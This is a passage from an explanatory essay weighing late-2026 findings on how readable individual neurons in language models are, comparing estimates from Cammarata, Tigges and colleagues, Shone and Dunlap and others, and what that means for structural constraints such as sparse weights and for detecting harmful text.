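Findings from late 2026 cast doubt on the belief behind structural constraints, that ordinary networks are hard to read. Cammarata recalls that *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability. Another 2023 project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons. Cammarata's newer estimate for Qwen3-32B is 90 percent, but it used better tools as well as a newer model, so the increase doesn't show how much the neurons themselves have changed.

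Cammarata presents the estimate as a rough number from preliminary audits, and as part of a working hypothesis. It depends on how weak an activation must be before it no longer counts, and on what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. Neurons could be readable even if Hilton is right, since someone can know what every part of a machine does without knowing how the parts work together.

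The experiments by Tigges and colleagues provide firmer evidence. In a model that sends each token through a few specialised groups of neurons, they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in those groups, and the language loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had a second model simulate how strongly a neuron would fire from its description alone, which undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Predictions of whether a neuron fires were 95 percent accurate, but the comparison was with random text, which made the task easier than, for example, telling a passage about Colorado from one about Utah.

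Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions, and their sparsity figures come from a single model. When inneratom-ai applied the same limit of 2.9 percent to 23 models, the share of neurons it had to keep in dense models fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3. Even the lower figure is well above the 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues kept, so their result may not apply to dense models.

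Shone and Dunlap's findings depend on judging a neuron by what it adds to the output rather than by what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it has a single function even though it responds to two unrelated subjects. Their figure of 1 percent or less therefore doesn't mean that 99 percent of neurons respond to only one subject. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these mostly represent related concepts.

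In AlexNet, an older image network, however, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations based on single neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components, the directions in which the network's activations vary most. This result is compatible with Cammarata's view that much of the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1, another early network, came from flaws that later architectures fixed. It suggests that readability depends on the architecture and so has to be checked for each new one.

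If the new findings hold, structural constraints offer less than they seemed to. Softmax linear units raised the share of interpretable neurons by 25 percentage points, but if 90 percent of a model's neurons are already interpretable, the share can rise by only 10 points. This argument is weaker for sparse weights, because their main benefit is that they leave fewer connections to examine. In a dense layer of the width that Gao and colleagues typically used, each neuron has 2,048 inputs, and knowing what each input represents doesn't explain how the neuron combines them. But Arora and colleagues have a method for tracing circuits through the neurons of ordinary models, so part of this benefit may be available without 100 times the computation.

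Labelled examples usually improve detection even when a model's neurons are readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behavior, they worked about as well as trained methods. People who know what they want to detect can label examples after training the model. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on reading trained models to monitor and explain unwanted behavior.
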